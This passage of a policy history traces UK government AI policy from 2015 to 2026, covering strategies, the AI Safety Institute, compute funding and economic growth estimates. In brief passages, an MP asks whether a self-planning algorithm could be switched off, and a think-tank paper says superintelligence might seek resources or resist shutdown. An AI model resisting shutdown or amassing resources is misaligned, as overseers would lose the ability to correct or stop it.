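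The committee recommended a standing commission on AI's social, ethical and legal implications. It also complained that the government had never set up the leadership council that a minister promised in March 2015 to coordinate robotics. When the committee asked why, the government replied that things had "moved on". Britain had just voted to leave the European Union, which provided about 80 per cent of the money for British robotics research, according to a 2015 estimate by the Prime Minister's science advisers.

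In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti delivered a review that ministers had commissioned on how to expand the UK's AI industry. Their 18 recommendations dealt mainly with skills, access to data, research and the use of AI by business, and none was for a programme to build general AI.

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK*, which distinguished general from narrow AI and concentrated on narrow AI, where the recent progress had been. The committee wanted some public investment money set aside to help small British AI companies grow. It also thought a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and the government agreed.

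That month the government and the industry also announced an AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion. It set up an Office for AI in Whitehall, a council of outside experts, and a centre to study the ethics of data. Other public money in these years paid for:

- 16 doctoral training centres, with up to £100 million for 1,000 new PhDs
- £46 million of fellowships for leading researchers
- £250 million for AI in the National Health Service
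- £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles
- £372 million of investment in British AI companies through the state-owned British Business Bank

Most of this spending was for training people and using AI in particular industries. This was reasonable for a government that expected general AI to be decades away. The money for companies was spread too thinly to create another DeepMind.

### "AI Nationalism"

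Hogarth's essay, published in June 2018, two months after the Sector Deal, is an early and unusually thorough case for state action on AI. He later chaired the government's AI taskforce, but at the time he was outside government and worried that ministers had the wrong strategy.

Hogarth expected machine learning to unsettle relations between countries in three ways: by creating huge businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by making new weapons possible, and by speeding up science itself. He thought the last might matter most, since a country whose AI helped it build a working fusion reactor, for example, would gain an enormous lead. He expected governments to compete over AI as they had over oil and nuclear weapons.

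He then listed measures a state can take, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The most common were paying for research, setting standards and subsidising investors. Less commonly, a state could invest in companies directly or become their main customer. The rarest measures were blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships, and nationalising a company. Hogarth expected governments to move towards the rarer measures. France had announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need official approval.

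The economic part of his case depended on tax. Seven American and Chinese companies were taking most of the gains from machine learning, and they paid especially little tax outside their home countries. If AI destroyed jobs in Britain while the profits went to California, a British government would have less money to redistribute to the people who lost them. This argument is better than a general appeal to prestige because it identifies a specific loss. But a country can also tax foreign companies on what they earn there, so the argument supports changing tax law at least as directly as buying laboratories.

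Hogarth believed that a medium-sized country could compete. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading research, and that Britain had a large share of them. The leading companies' computing costs, in the hundreds of millions, were small compared with government budgets. He asked what would happen if Britain spent something closer to its £45 billion defence budget on AI, instead of about £500 million over several years. He did not say what the money would buy, and 700 experts could not have put that much to use quickly. Sutherland had made much the same objection to a far smaller sum in 1972.

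Neither main party seemed interested. Conservative MPs kept reminding Hogarth of British Leyland, the failed state-backed car maker, while Labour's leaders cared more about the railways. Foreign governments had paid closer attention to DeepMind's work in London. South Korea announced $863 million for AI research, partly in response to AlphaGo's victory, and Hogarth calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China.

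He was uneasy about his own conclusion. He called nationalism dangerous and expected a race between states to bring AGI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. He wanted AI to be a global public good under an international non-profit body, and hoped that strong smaller countries would make this more likely because more than two powers would then have influence. That is possible, but he offered little evidence for it, and a British company financed to compete with Google would also have added a competitor to the race he feared. The AI Now Institute calls the essay prescient but argues that describing AI development as a race has misled British policy.

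### The 2021 strategy

In January 2021 the government's council of AI experts called for a national strategy, and ministers published one that September. The minister Nadine Dorries presented it to the Commons in her *2021 Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which listed DeepMind among the UK-based companies that made Britain a world leader.

The strategy gave the government's position on AGI, five years after the government had struggled to explain its AI policy. Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose aims conflict with those of people. They noted that people had been predicting since the 1950s that AI breakthroughs were "about 20 years away", and said that the government's first concern was the systems already in use. But they also accepted that concern about AI safety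 extended beyond the fringes of the field, and committed the government to monitoring the technology and steering it in a "human-aligned direction".

The promised actions were more modest. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks. Within six months, the government would set up teams to scan for developments in AI safety. Over a longer period, officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. None of these promises came with a budget. The strategy was far more specific about visas, skills courses and technical standards.

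Ministers had promised a review of Britain's computing needs within six months and a White Paper on regulation in early 2022, but neither appeared until March 2023. In an interim paper in July 2022, they asked regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, which left little scope to address a danger that had only been forecast. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the British government had no team that could test such a model.

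## 2023 to mid-2024: from a British model to a safety institute

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. Before it appeared, British officials had mostly discussed general AI as a future possibility. Even without an agreed definition of AGI, it was now clear that one program could help with the work of most offices, and that an American company controlled it.

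The AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, responded within weeks. Its December memo, *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity* (2022), warned that without a national capability Britain risked "handing the keys" to overseas companies. It called for a large computing facility, research on how to build the models, a doctoral training centre and help for start-ups.

In February 2023 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence from Microsoft and Google for its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP trained in biology, asked whether anyone could switch off an algorithm that made its own long-term plans. Microsoft's Hugh Milward said he did not know what such an algorithm was, or who would be developing one in a company like his. Jen Gennai of Google said she was not worried about losing control, because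 people set the objectives. Less than four years later, both companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

### The case for BritGPT

Wendy Hall, who had co-written the 2017 review and sat on the AI Council, gave evidence in the same session. She conceded that Britain would not compete with Google or Microsoft, but said it "absolutely" needed a large language model of its own. Her main example was the health service. She argued that a model trained on NHS records would learn from data people could trust, while ChatGPT had picked up errors and biases from the internet. She questioned whether Britain should rely on foreign technology for something so powerful, and thought that it would end up doing so if the government did nothing, as it already had with cloud computing.

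Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and another member of the council, told MPs that without a British effort the country would have "handed over control in a very significant way". Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, wanted university researchers to be able to examine these systems as thoroughly as the companies did, and compared this to testing aviation software.

Hall's health example is mostly about who holds the data. A hospital can keep its records in Britain and still use a foreign model, if the supplier lets it run a copy on British servers. A model trained only on medical records would also have little general knowledge, so someone would first have to build or buy a general model. Hall said the project did not need the government's money, because "the money is out there". She did not say whose money she meant, and an investor who could back the leading American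 AI companies had little reason to pay for a weaker British model.

### Blair and Hague ask for haste

In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague backed a much larger plan. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) called for ten times the planned increase in public computing power, and for an exascale computer (one that does a billion billion calculations a second) within a year instead of by 2026. The report estimated that under existing plans the British state in 2026 would have only about as much compute as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, shared among many users. It estimated total government spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year, and called for spending on the scale of HS2, a high-speed railway costing tens of billions of pounds.

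They estimated that the compute used to train leading models doubled roughly every six months. Over ten years that makes 20 doublings:

2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

A model in 2033 would therefore use about a million times as much compute as one in 2023, though they doubted that the trend would fully hold. The same growth rate poses a problem for their own request, because a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, which the leading companies would outgrow in 20 months.

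The plan's centrepiece was a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. It would develop ways to inspect and contain advanced models, advise governments on expected advances, and look for new kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily. It would keep close to the most advanced work but push capabilities further only if safety improved too. Companies might at first pledge to hand over their models for inspection, and the law might later require it. Sentinel would invite other countries to join, and it would eventually supply the expertise for an international regulator. As a guide to cost, Macon-Cooney and colleagues cited DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year, and they thought no laboratory would be better than one too poorly funded to matter globally.

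Supporters of urgent investment argued that Britain depended too heavily on DeepMind and might never catch up if it fell further behind. They warned that competition gave companies a reason to put safety second, and that a company with very advanced AI might become more powerful than the state. They also argued that officials could not regulate something they did not understand, and that regulation would require continuous research because the models kept surprising their own makers.

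The fear of never catching up is a poor argument for buying computers, because they would soon be out of date. The point about understanding is better, because expertise still takes longer to acquire than computers, as it did in Lighthill's day. Macon-Cooney and colleagues themselves told officials to stay flexible and avoid long contracts, since nobody could predict how AI would develop. That advice is much more consistent with funding a laboratory of experts than with committing to spend as much as a railway would cost.

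They also wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, complaining that official advisers had overlooked language models until ChatGPT made headlines. Ministers disbanded it the following month. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, later denied that the council had failed but said its quarterly meetings were too slow.

### Superintelligence and the free market

In a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, Axiotes and Bolland (2023) favour lower corporation tax, easier visas and light regulation, but they also treat superintelligence as a danger that needs public action. Such a system might pursue its own goals, and might seek resources or resist being switched off because both would help with almost any goal. Axiotes and Bolland estimated that fewer than 300 people worked directly on AI safety, against tens of thousands trying to make AI more capable. Axiotes worked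 for Conjecture, a British AI safety company, and so had a professional interest in the subject.

They also suggested that AI short of superintelligence could bring economic growth of 30 per cent a year, which would double the size of an economy every 2.6 years. Their "conservative" alternative was a Goldman Sachs estimate of a total gain of 7 per cent over about a decade. British growth has not come close to 30 per cent a year.

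Axiotes and Bolland proposed a "British Compute Reserve", under which the government would commit in advance to buying computing time from private suppliers for departments and non-profit organisations. Independent auditors would have to inspect the largest and riskiest training runs, and cash prizes would reward answers to open questions in safety research. They did not ask the state to build AI itself. A public language model was optional, and if ministers wanted one, Axiotes and Bolland asked only that safety researchers should be able to use it.

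### The taskforce changes its job

The UK government had already set aside an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it announced in April 2023 in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Foundation models are general-purpose models, including language models, that people can adapt to particular tasks. According to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), ministers modelled the taskforce on the body that had bought Covid-19 vaccines, and wanted it to develop safe and reliable AI and keep Britain competitive.

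Unlike the vaccine taskforce, this one had no single obvious job. In its announcement, the government promised "sovereign capabilities" without saying whether it meant a British model, a computing facility or a team of specialists. Tech Monitor reported that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, would not commit any of the taskforce's resources to a sovereign model, which people had begun to call BritGPT. That April, the AI Council had instead suggested a "proving ground" where experts would assess models' abilities and limits before anyone deployed them.

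On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. Eleven days later the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, so the turn towards safety had begun before he arrived. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its work on the risks of the most advanced models. In a statement to Parliament that month, they said the original £100 million was to help Britain "adopt" safe AI, and no longer used the word "build".

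That September, Hogarth explained his priorities to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Large language models*, 2023). Sunak had told him to quickly recruit researchers who could work out what safeguards AI needed. He had found one machine-learning researcher in the department, who had left a doctorate to advise the secretary of state. After 11 weeks he had ten people with real experience of frontier AI, though some candidates could earn ten times as much in the private sector.

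Hogarth's main argument was that companies were "marking their own homework". He said OpenAI had earnestly tried to assess GPT-4 before releasing it, but the public could not keep relying on developers to judge their own products. He worried most about cyber attacks and biological weapons. The intelligence services knew about those threats but had few people who understood the models, so he put the head of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, on an advisory board with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

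Dido Harding, a Conservative peer, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and asked whether the taskforce had given up on opportunities. Hogarth called this "a sequencing challenge". He said that people were warning of large harms, and that dealing with those first would leave the taskforce freer to think about benefits later. Harding remarked that £100 million would buy quite a lot of researchers, and Hogarth asked her how many he should have.

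### Bletchley and the new institute

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. The government also announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, now known as AISI. Ordinary civil servants kept the job of increasing the use of AI in public services, which had been among the taskforce's core tasks.

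Later that month, Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the institute would test frontier models, carry out and fund basic safety research, and exchange information with other governments. He expected it to receive about £65 million a year, or roughly £400 million by the end of the decade, provided it kept proving its value.

Cost is a large part of the case for this choice. Epoch, a research group, told the Lords that building and maintaining the infrastructure for a language model would cost $300 million to $600 million. Renting enough compute to train one might cost $40 million to $100 million. The taskforce's first £100 million, then worth about $125 million, would have rented enough compute for one training run at the top of that range or three at the bottom. Any model this produced might have been out of date within a year or two. The more recent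 price of an advanced model is £1 billion, about 15 times AISI's annual budget.

Testers avoid most of that expense because someone else has already trained the model. They need only enough compute to run it and look for its limits, for example by training it a little further on specialised material to see how dangerous it could become if misused. A few dozen good researchers can do useful work of this kind, but they could not build a competitor to GPT-4 with £65 million.

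The weakness of the cheaper choice is that testers depend on the companies for access. The companies had agreed to testing voluntarily and could change their minds. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told the Lords that safety work often needs the skills people gain by building commercial models, so a country that builds no models may eventually run short of testers. For the time being, Hogarth could hire people who had learned those skills elsewhere.

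### The Lords object

The fullest criticism came in February 2024, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee praised the summit but concluded that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". When it published the report, it warned that Britain could miss an AI "goldrush". Hall had complained to the committee that ministers had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and were neglecting skills, adoption by industry and support for workers whose jobs would change.

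The peers argued that without successful companies and universities, Britain would lose its best people to other countries, then its influence over international standards, and finally its ability to do the safety work itself. They asked for more compute, more doctoral places and better support for companies that grow out of university research.

According to figures in the committee's own report, however, ministers had promised £1.4 billion for computing in 2023, three and a half times AISI's budget for the rest of the decade. When the committee wrote, safety was far more prominent in the government's speeches than in its spending. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers much the same. A new government shelved much of the computing money later in 2024.

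They also wanted ministers to deal with current and near-term harms. They expected language models to make existing crimes cheaper and easier over the next three years, especially fraud, cyber attacks, terrorist propaganda and the production of child sexual abuse images. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that anyone could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The peers also worried about discrimination and about a few large companies dominating the market and influencing the rules.

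They called concerns about existential risk, meaning a threat to human life across the world, "exaggerated". They wrote that such a disaster was almost certain not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten. Their evidence was mixed. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought such models were only "a piece of the puzzle" and could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

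That is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of global catastrophe within a decade. The committee probably meant a much lower risk, since it also wrote of a "remote chance", which is 5 per cent or less on the same scale. Even a 1 per cent risk would justify spending more than the £65 million a year that AISI was due to receive, if the institute could reduce that risk.

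The peers were more concerned about catastrophe than their most quoted sentence suggests. They thought a lesser catastrophe, with more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, was unlikely within three years but possible. McLean had confirmed to them that there were no agreed warning signs, and they asked AISI to identify some as an immediate priority. Although they criticised the safety agenda, they wanted tougher rules than the government did, with compulsory tests for the riskiest models, because they thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies.

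Camrose had rejected the choice between safety and innovation as "a false dichotomy" when he gave evidence. He said people would not adopt AI unless they could trust it, so safety was a precondition for innovation. He admitted that the emphasis had shifted since the spring and wished that ministers could talk about both equally. His argument works well for a hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic tool, but less well for a minister with one budget and few AI experts, who has to decide what those experts should do first.

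### What the Lords heard about a sovereign model

The committee considered three ways for the government to get its own model for public services:

- Buying a commercial model would be quick and cheap, but ministers would have little say over its safeguards or its handling of data, and would depend on the supplier.
- Building one from scratch would give them the most control, at high cost and with a serious risk of failure.
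- Paying an outside developer to build one to the government's specifications, and then running it on secure government computers, would fall somewhere between the two.

The peers preferred the third option and asked ministers to study whether it was feasible. Departments could adapt the model with British health, geographical and statistical data. The peers thought it was too early to use such a model in the legal system or critical infrastructure.

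Camrose saw the attraction "in principle" but wanted to wait for evidence about the next generation of models, which he expected during 2024. Waiting was sensible because a model ordered at the end of 2023 would have had to compete with better and cheaper commercial ones soon after delivery, and the government could still order one later. Late in 2024 the machine-learning researcher Lionel Tarassenko, by then a peer himself, called a bespoke model for the public sector "pointless", according to The Stack. A policy brief from the University of Cambridge (2023) had already called the hope of leading the world in foundation models "unrealistic" because of the capital and compute required, and recommended that Britain try to lead in using them instead.

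Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company, suggested to peers that the government could instead support open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He said France had just committed €40 million to open-source development and Abu Dhabi had paid for the most powerful open language model then available. A country that supported open models would not need to own the world's best model, but it would have no control over who used the model it had paid for.

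### How the forecasts have fared

Supporters of a British model were right about dependence on foreign models, as the new biosecurity laboratory's reliance on American ones shows. Macon-Cooney and colleagues were also right about the rising cost of training, although that cost makes it harder to believe that BritGPT could have kept up.

Their warning about an underfunded laboratory has proved less accurate. AISI began with a small fraction of the money they thought necessary, but it has gained enough access to leading models for the government to keep expanding it. That access is still largely voluntary, as the Lords feared.

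The Lords' short-term forecasts have mostly held. No AI disaster has killed a thousand people in Britain, though the committee's three-year forecast period runs until February 2027. The losers accepted the result of the July 2024 general election, so it did not lead to the committee's worst case for disinformation, a long dispute over the result of a national election.

Its reassurance about the longer term has held up poorly. Language-model agents can now plan and complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Russell's point about planning is much less reassuring. Concern about existential risk has also grown, although the peers hoped it would decline as people came to understand the technology. AISI issued its own warning in November 2026.

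## Mid-2024 to 2025: economic growth becomes the main reason

In March 2023 the Conservative government promised £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, a pool of public computers for AI researchers. It later chose the University of Edinburgh to host the supercomputer. Labour won the July 2024 general election and in August shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* breaks this down into £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for the Research Resource. Another £300 million for the Resource was kept because it was already in the budget.

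By then, Edinburgh had put up a £31 million building for the machine, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘science’s HS2 moment’*. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, blamed his predecessors for never setting the money aside. In November he told MPs that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year, as BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported. Both sides could be right, because one year's underspend would not fund a machine that takes several years to build and run.

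The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, revived the project ten months later with up to £750 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025). The scientific case was much the same, but the government had now held a spending review. Ministers and their opponents had argued publicly about who failed to budget for the machine, and hardly at all about the consequences of a delay. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, wanted a long-term plan that did not depend on political whim.

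The machine would serve every science that needs heavy calculation, so it was always a poor test of whether general AI was urgent. While they waited, researchers still had ARCHER2, the existing national machine at Edinburgh, whose life the government extended to November 2026.

### "An AI maker, not an AI taker"

Within days of the election, ministers asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national plan for AI. The UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which made 50 recommendations, on 13 January. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the tone had shifted from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

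Clifford divided the plan into three parts. The first covered computers, data and skilled people, and the second covered the use of AI in public services and business. In the third, he argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He thought that the people and countries who decide how advanced systems work, and what values they reflect, would have great influence over everyone else. He said Britain therefore needed "national champions" at the frontier, to share in the profits and to have a say in how AI is governed. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others would have to import them, and that he wanted Britain to be an exporter.

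Clifford called this an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from using existing AI and from its investment in computers and people. If progress continued and Britain had no stake, decisions about science and work would be made abroad. The first half of that argument holds for training people, who are useful in either case, but it is much weaker for a stake in a frontier company, which could lose all its value if the company fell behind. The bet is therefore safest for spending least connected to making frontier AI.

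Clifford also wrote that investors alone would not fund a new challenger in the next two or three years, because the leading companies were so far ahead. Their lead is a reason for the state to step in, but it also suggests that the challenger would lose. He named Singapore's Economic Development Board and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry in the 1960s as models for a more active state. The Japanese ministry had famous successes in that period, but it later started the failed Fifth Generation project.

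The plan relied mainly on a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. The unit could invest in companies, form joint ventures, and offer them computing sites, public data and help recruiting from abroad. In return, the state would get a share of the gains and some influence over the technology. Ministers accepted the idea and later gave the unit up to £500 million, which it began to invest in British companies in 2026.

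The UK government's progress update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published a year after the plan, reported that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Many of the commitments were modest, so the count is a weak measure of results. On several recommendations about data, for example, the government had agreed only to "explore how it will take forward" the proposal. The update's section on homegrown AI listed computing time for researchers, a drug-discovery dataset and a fellowship scheme, but no national champion at the frontier.

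### The twenty-fold target

Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource to grow at least 20-fold by 2030, which he thought would let researchers train several AI models a year. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025, adopted the target and promised up to £2 billion, more than the government had cancelled the summer before. Over £1 billion was for the Research Resource, and up to £750 million was for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, due by 2027. BABL AI's *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership* gives the Research Resource's planned growth as from 21 to 420 AI exaflops, a measure of speed that uses less precise arithmetic than most scientific work needs.

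Twenty-fold sounds enormous, but the Action Plan assumed in a footnote that AI's computing needs would grow four-fold every year, the same rate that Blair and Hague's report had used. Over the five years from 2025 to 2030 that comes to

4^5 = 1,024

The Research Resource would therefore fall behind by a factor of about 50. Clifford himself said that Britain had to "run to stand still". A university group can still do valuable work with such machines, such as on models of materials or proteins, but the target would not have let Britain keep up with the companies that build general AI.

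Falling prices are a reason to wait. According to another footnote, a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 will buy eight times as much computing as in 2025, so a 20-fold expansion then would cost only 2.5 times as much as the original machines. But researchers need computers during those five years, so the sensible policy is to buy in stages. The industry body techUK welcomed the roadmap but wanted more detail on how it would bring together Britain's scattered talent, machines and management.

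### A new name for AISI

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyber attacks, weapons and serious crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its stated research areas stayed the same, however. The Action Plan had listed them as testing models, foundational safety and society's resilience, and the government named the same three in its update a year later. By then the institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested 30 frontier models, and had received £240 million in the 2025 spending review.

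AISI's legal position changed even less. In January 2025 the UK government said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult on a law covering the most powerful models. The progress update mentions neither. The government, which wanted growth and had promised not to scare off AI companies, kept paying for tests but left the companies free to refuse them.

### How £47 billion a year became a headline

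When it launched the plan, the UK government said in a press release that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade. The percentage comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which expected AI to add 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year to British productivity, according to Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024). The economy might grow by as much as 16 per cent in total, mostly in the first decade.

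The press release did not explain the cash figure, but it is easy to come close to it. Britain's gross domestic product (GDP) was about £2.9 trillion in 2024, and 1.5 per cent a year for ten years gives

£2.9 trillion × (1.015^10 − 1) ≈ £466 billion

A tenth of that is £47 billion. If officials calculated the figure this way, AI adds £47 billion to annual output each year, on top of the gains from earlier years. In the tenth year, the economy would produce £466 billion more than it would without AI. At the bottom of the IMF's range, 0.9 per cent, the gain in the tenth year would be about £272 billion.

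The calculation also assumes that the full 1.5 per cent comes in the first year and every year after, although firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. In July 2025 the Treasury minister Livermore (2025) still used the 1.5-point figure in *Business*, a written answer to Parliament, but made it conditional on Britain embracing AI "fully and safely".

### Three different sums of £400 billion

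The Action Plan's second headline number was £400 billion by 2030. Asked for the evidence, Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that it came from a 2023 report that the consultancy Public First wrote for Google, which sells AI. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Public First qualified the figure with the phrase "under the right conditions". Narayan did not withdraw the figure, but he gave a newer official estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, and called it "hugely uncertain".

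The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) explains how the science department reached the newer estimate. It began with work by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which expects AI to add between 0.39 and 1.27 percentage points a year to British labour productivity over ten years. Officials assumed that 5 per cent of the economy had adopted AI in 2024 and that adoption would then grow by a constant multiple each year. In the medium scenario it reaches 47 per cent in 2034. The calculation for 2030 has four steps:

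- Adoption in 2030 is 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^0.6 = 19.2%.
- This is 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8% of the adoption expected in 2034.
- The full ten-year gain is 1.0097^10 − 1 = 10.1%, so the gain by 2030 is 40.8% × 10.1% = 4.1%.
- Applied to an economy of £2,840 billion, that is about £117 billion.

The economy here means gross value added (GVA), which is GDP without most taxes on products. The same method can be extended to 2034, when GVA should be roughly £3 trillion.

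| Scenario | Adoption in 2034 | Added growth per year (points) | Gain in 2030 | Gain in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 0.39 | £55 billion | £120 billion |
| Medium | 47% | 0.97 | £117 billion | £300 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 1.27 | £140 billion | £400 billion |

In November 2026 MPs again quoted "up to £400 billion", this time as an OECD-based gain after ten years. The figure matches the rapid scenario, since 13.5 per cent of £3 trillion is about £405 billion. But that is the most optimistic of the three scenarios, and the gain comes four years later than promised in the Action Plan.

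*The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity*, by the consultancy BCG, also estimates a gain of £400 billion, but this is the total over a decade, from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. It averages £40 billion a year, a tenth of what Public First expected in 2030 alone. When a speech quotes £400 billion, the figure is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which year or years it covers.

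### What the estimates assume

To estimate how much AI could raise productivity, economists usually start by multiplying the share of tasks it could help with by the saving on each task. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an IMF staff paper, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) found estimates of 23 to 80 per cent for that share. Experiments on individual tasks suggest productivity gains of 15 to 55 per cent. Multiplying the two low figures gives a total gain of about 3 per cent, and multiplying the two high ones gives 44 per cent, before any assumption about how quickly the gains would arrive.

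The OECD judged that AI could affect about half of the tasks in IT services, or almost 80 per cent if AI's capabilities expanded, according to the UK government's *AI Adoption Plan* for the digital sector. The government's estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion allows for better software around the models but assumes "no significant uplift in AI capabilities". That assumption already looks too cautious, since AI agents can now finish long tasks that the systems of 2024 could not. Ministers have used the estimate to support an ambition to build frontier AI, but because of this assumption it measures the value of using AI much like what already exists, not the value of general AI.

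The newest IMF figures are well below those in the 2025 press release. Bellon and colleagues expect AI to raise British output by 8 per cent after ten years, or about 0.8 per cent a year, roughly half the top of the Fund's 2024 range. They expect total factor productivity, the output a country gets from the same amount of labour and equipment, to rise by only 1.4 per cent over the decade. The rest of the 8 per cent comes from firms investing more in AI, and some of that money goes to foreign suppliers. They assume that AI cuts the cost of each automated task by 27 per cent and spreads twice as fast as earlier automation. They also assume, generously, that Britain has fixed its planning delays, energy prices and shortage of finance for growing firms.

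The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the office expects most of the effect in the second half of the decade. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was more optimistic about the present, saying in November 2026 that AI was already starting to help the economy, according to Investment Week's *BoE’s Bailey* (2026). His claim is hard to check because the Office for National Statistics is still working out how to compile an account of AI's contribution, according to its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

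### Most of the gains come from use

All of these estimates, including Public First's, are mainly about the effects of using AI. The Action Plan's sentence about £400 billion begins with "AI adoption". Stanton (2025) reports in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* that Public First later said half of its £400 billion depended on getting workers to use the technology. A solicitor in Leeds who drafts contracts faster with an American model still adds to British output.

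History mostly supports this objection to the "maker" argument. Bellon and colleagues review the spread of computers and the internet from the 1990s and find that most of the productivity gains came from industries that used the technology, such as finance and distribution. The industries that made it were too small a share of the economy to contribute as much. The UK government accepts this. Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (June 2026) says that most of the benefits of earlier technologies went to the countries and firms that adopted them best, not to those that developed them. The British Chambers of Commerce's essay collection, *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), uses the slogan "Innovation creates possibility. Adoption creates prosperity" to make the same point.

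Supporters of making AI in the UK reply that users gain from a technology, but its makers collect the profits, pay tax on them where they are based, employ the best-paid specialists, and can set terms for everyone else. The history of computers also gives this argument some support. Information technology raised growth more in the United States than in Europe, partly because Americans used it better and partly because they had a larger industry making it.

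The evidence on profits is mixed so far. Bellon and colleagues, writing in mid-2026, cite a gross margin of 75 per cent at the chip company Nvidia, but most large AI companies were losing money at the time. The price of using AI had been falling by about 90 per cent a year, which benefits customers. If that continues, a country may pay for a model while the model's users abroad get most of the value. If a few companies become able to raise prices, the case for owning a model will look much stronger.

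Using AI can also raise tax revenue. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* estimates that rapid uptake could bring the Treasury up to £40 billion a year within a decade and £100 billion a year by 2040, because people and firms across the economy would earn more. The scenario is optimistic and the institute favours AI, but these gains do not depend on Britain owning a frontier company. Tax from such a company would depend on it making a profit, which most of its potential rivals have yet to do.

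The government's strongest job figures are for data centres. It says five AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster planning decisions and easier access to power, have brought in £28.2 billion of investment and will create more than 15,000 jobs. That is about £1.9 million of investment per job, and few people in a data centre do AI research. Research jobs are a better argument for making AI, but DeepMind has kept thousands of them in London under American ownership. Bellon and colleagues put the pay premium for AI specialists at 14 per cent, but people who install and adapt AI in ordinary companies also receive it.

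### Bargaining power as insurance

The case for the UK making its own AI is strongest if it could lose access to foreign AI. In *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, Koopman (2026) reports the worry that a few foreign companies could gain too much power over British firms and public services.

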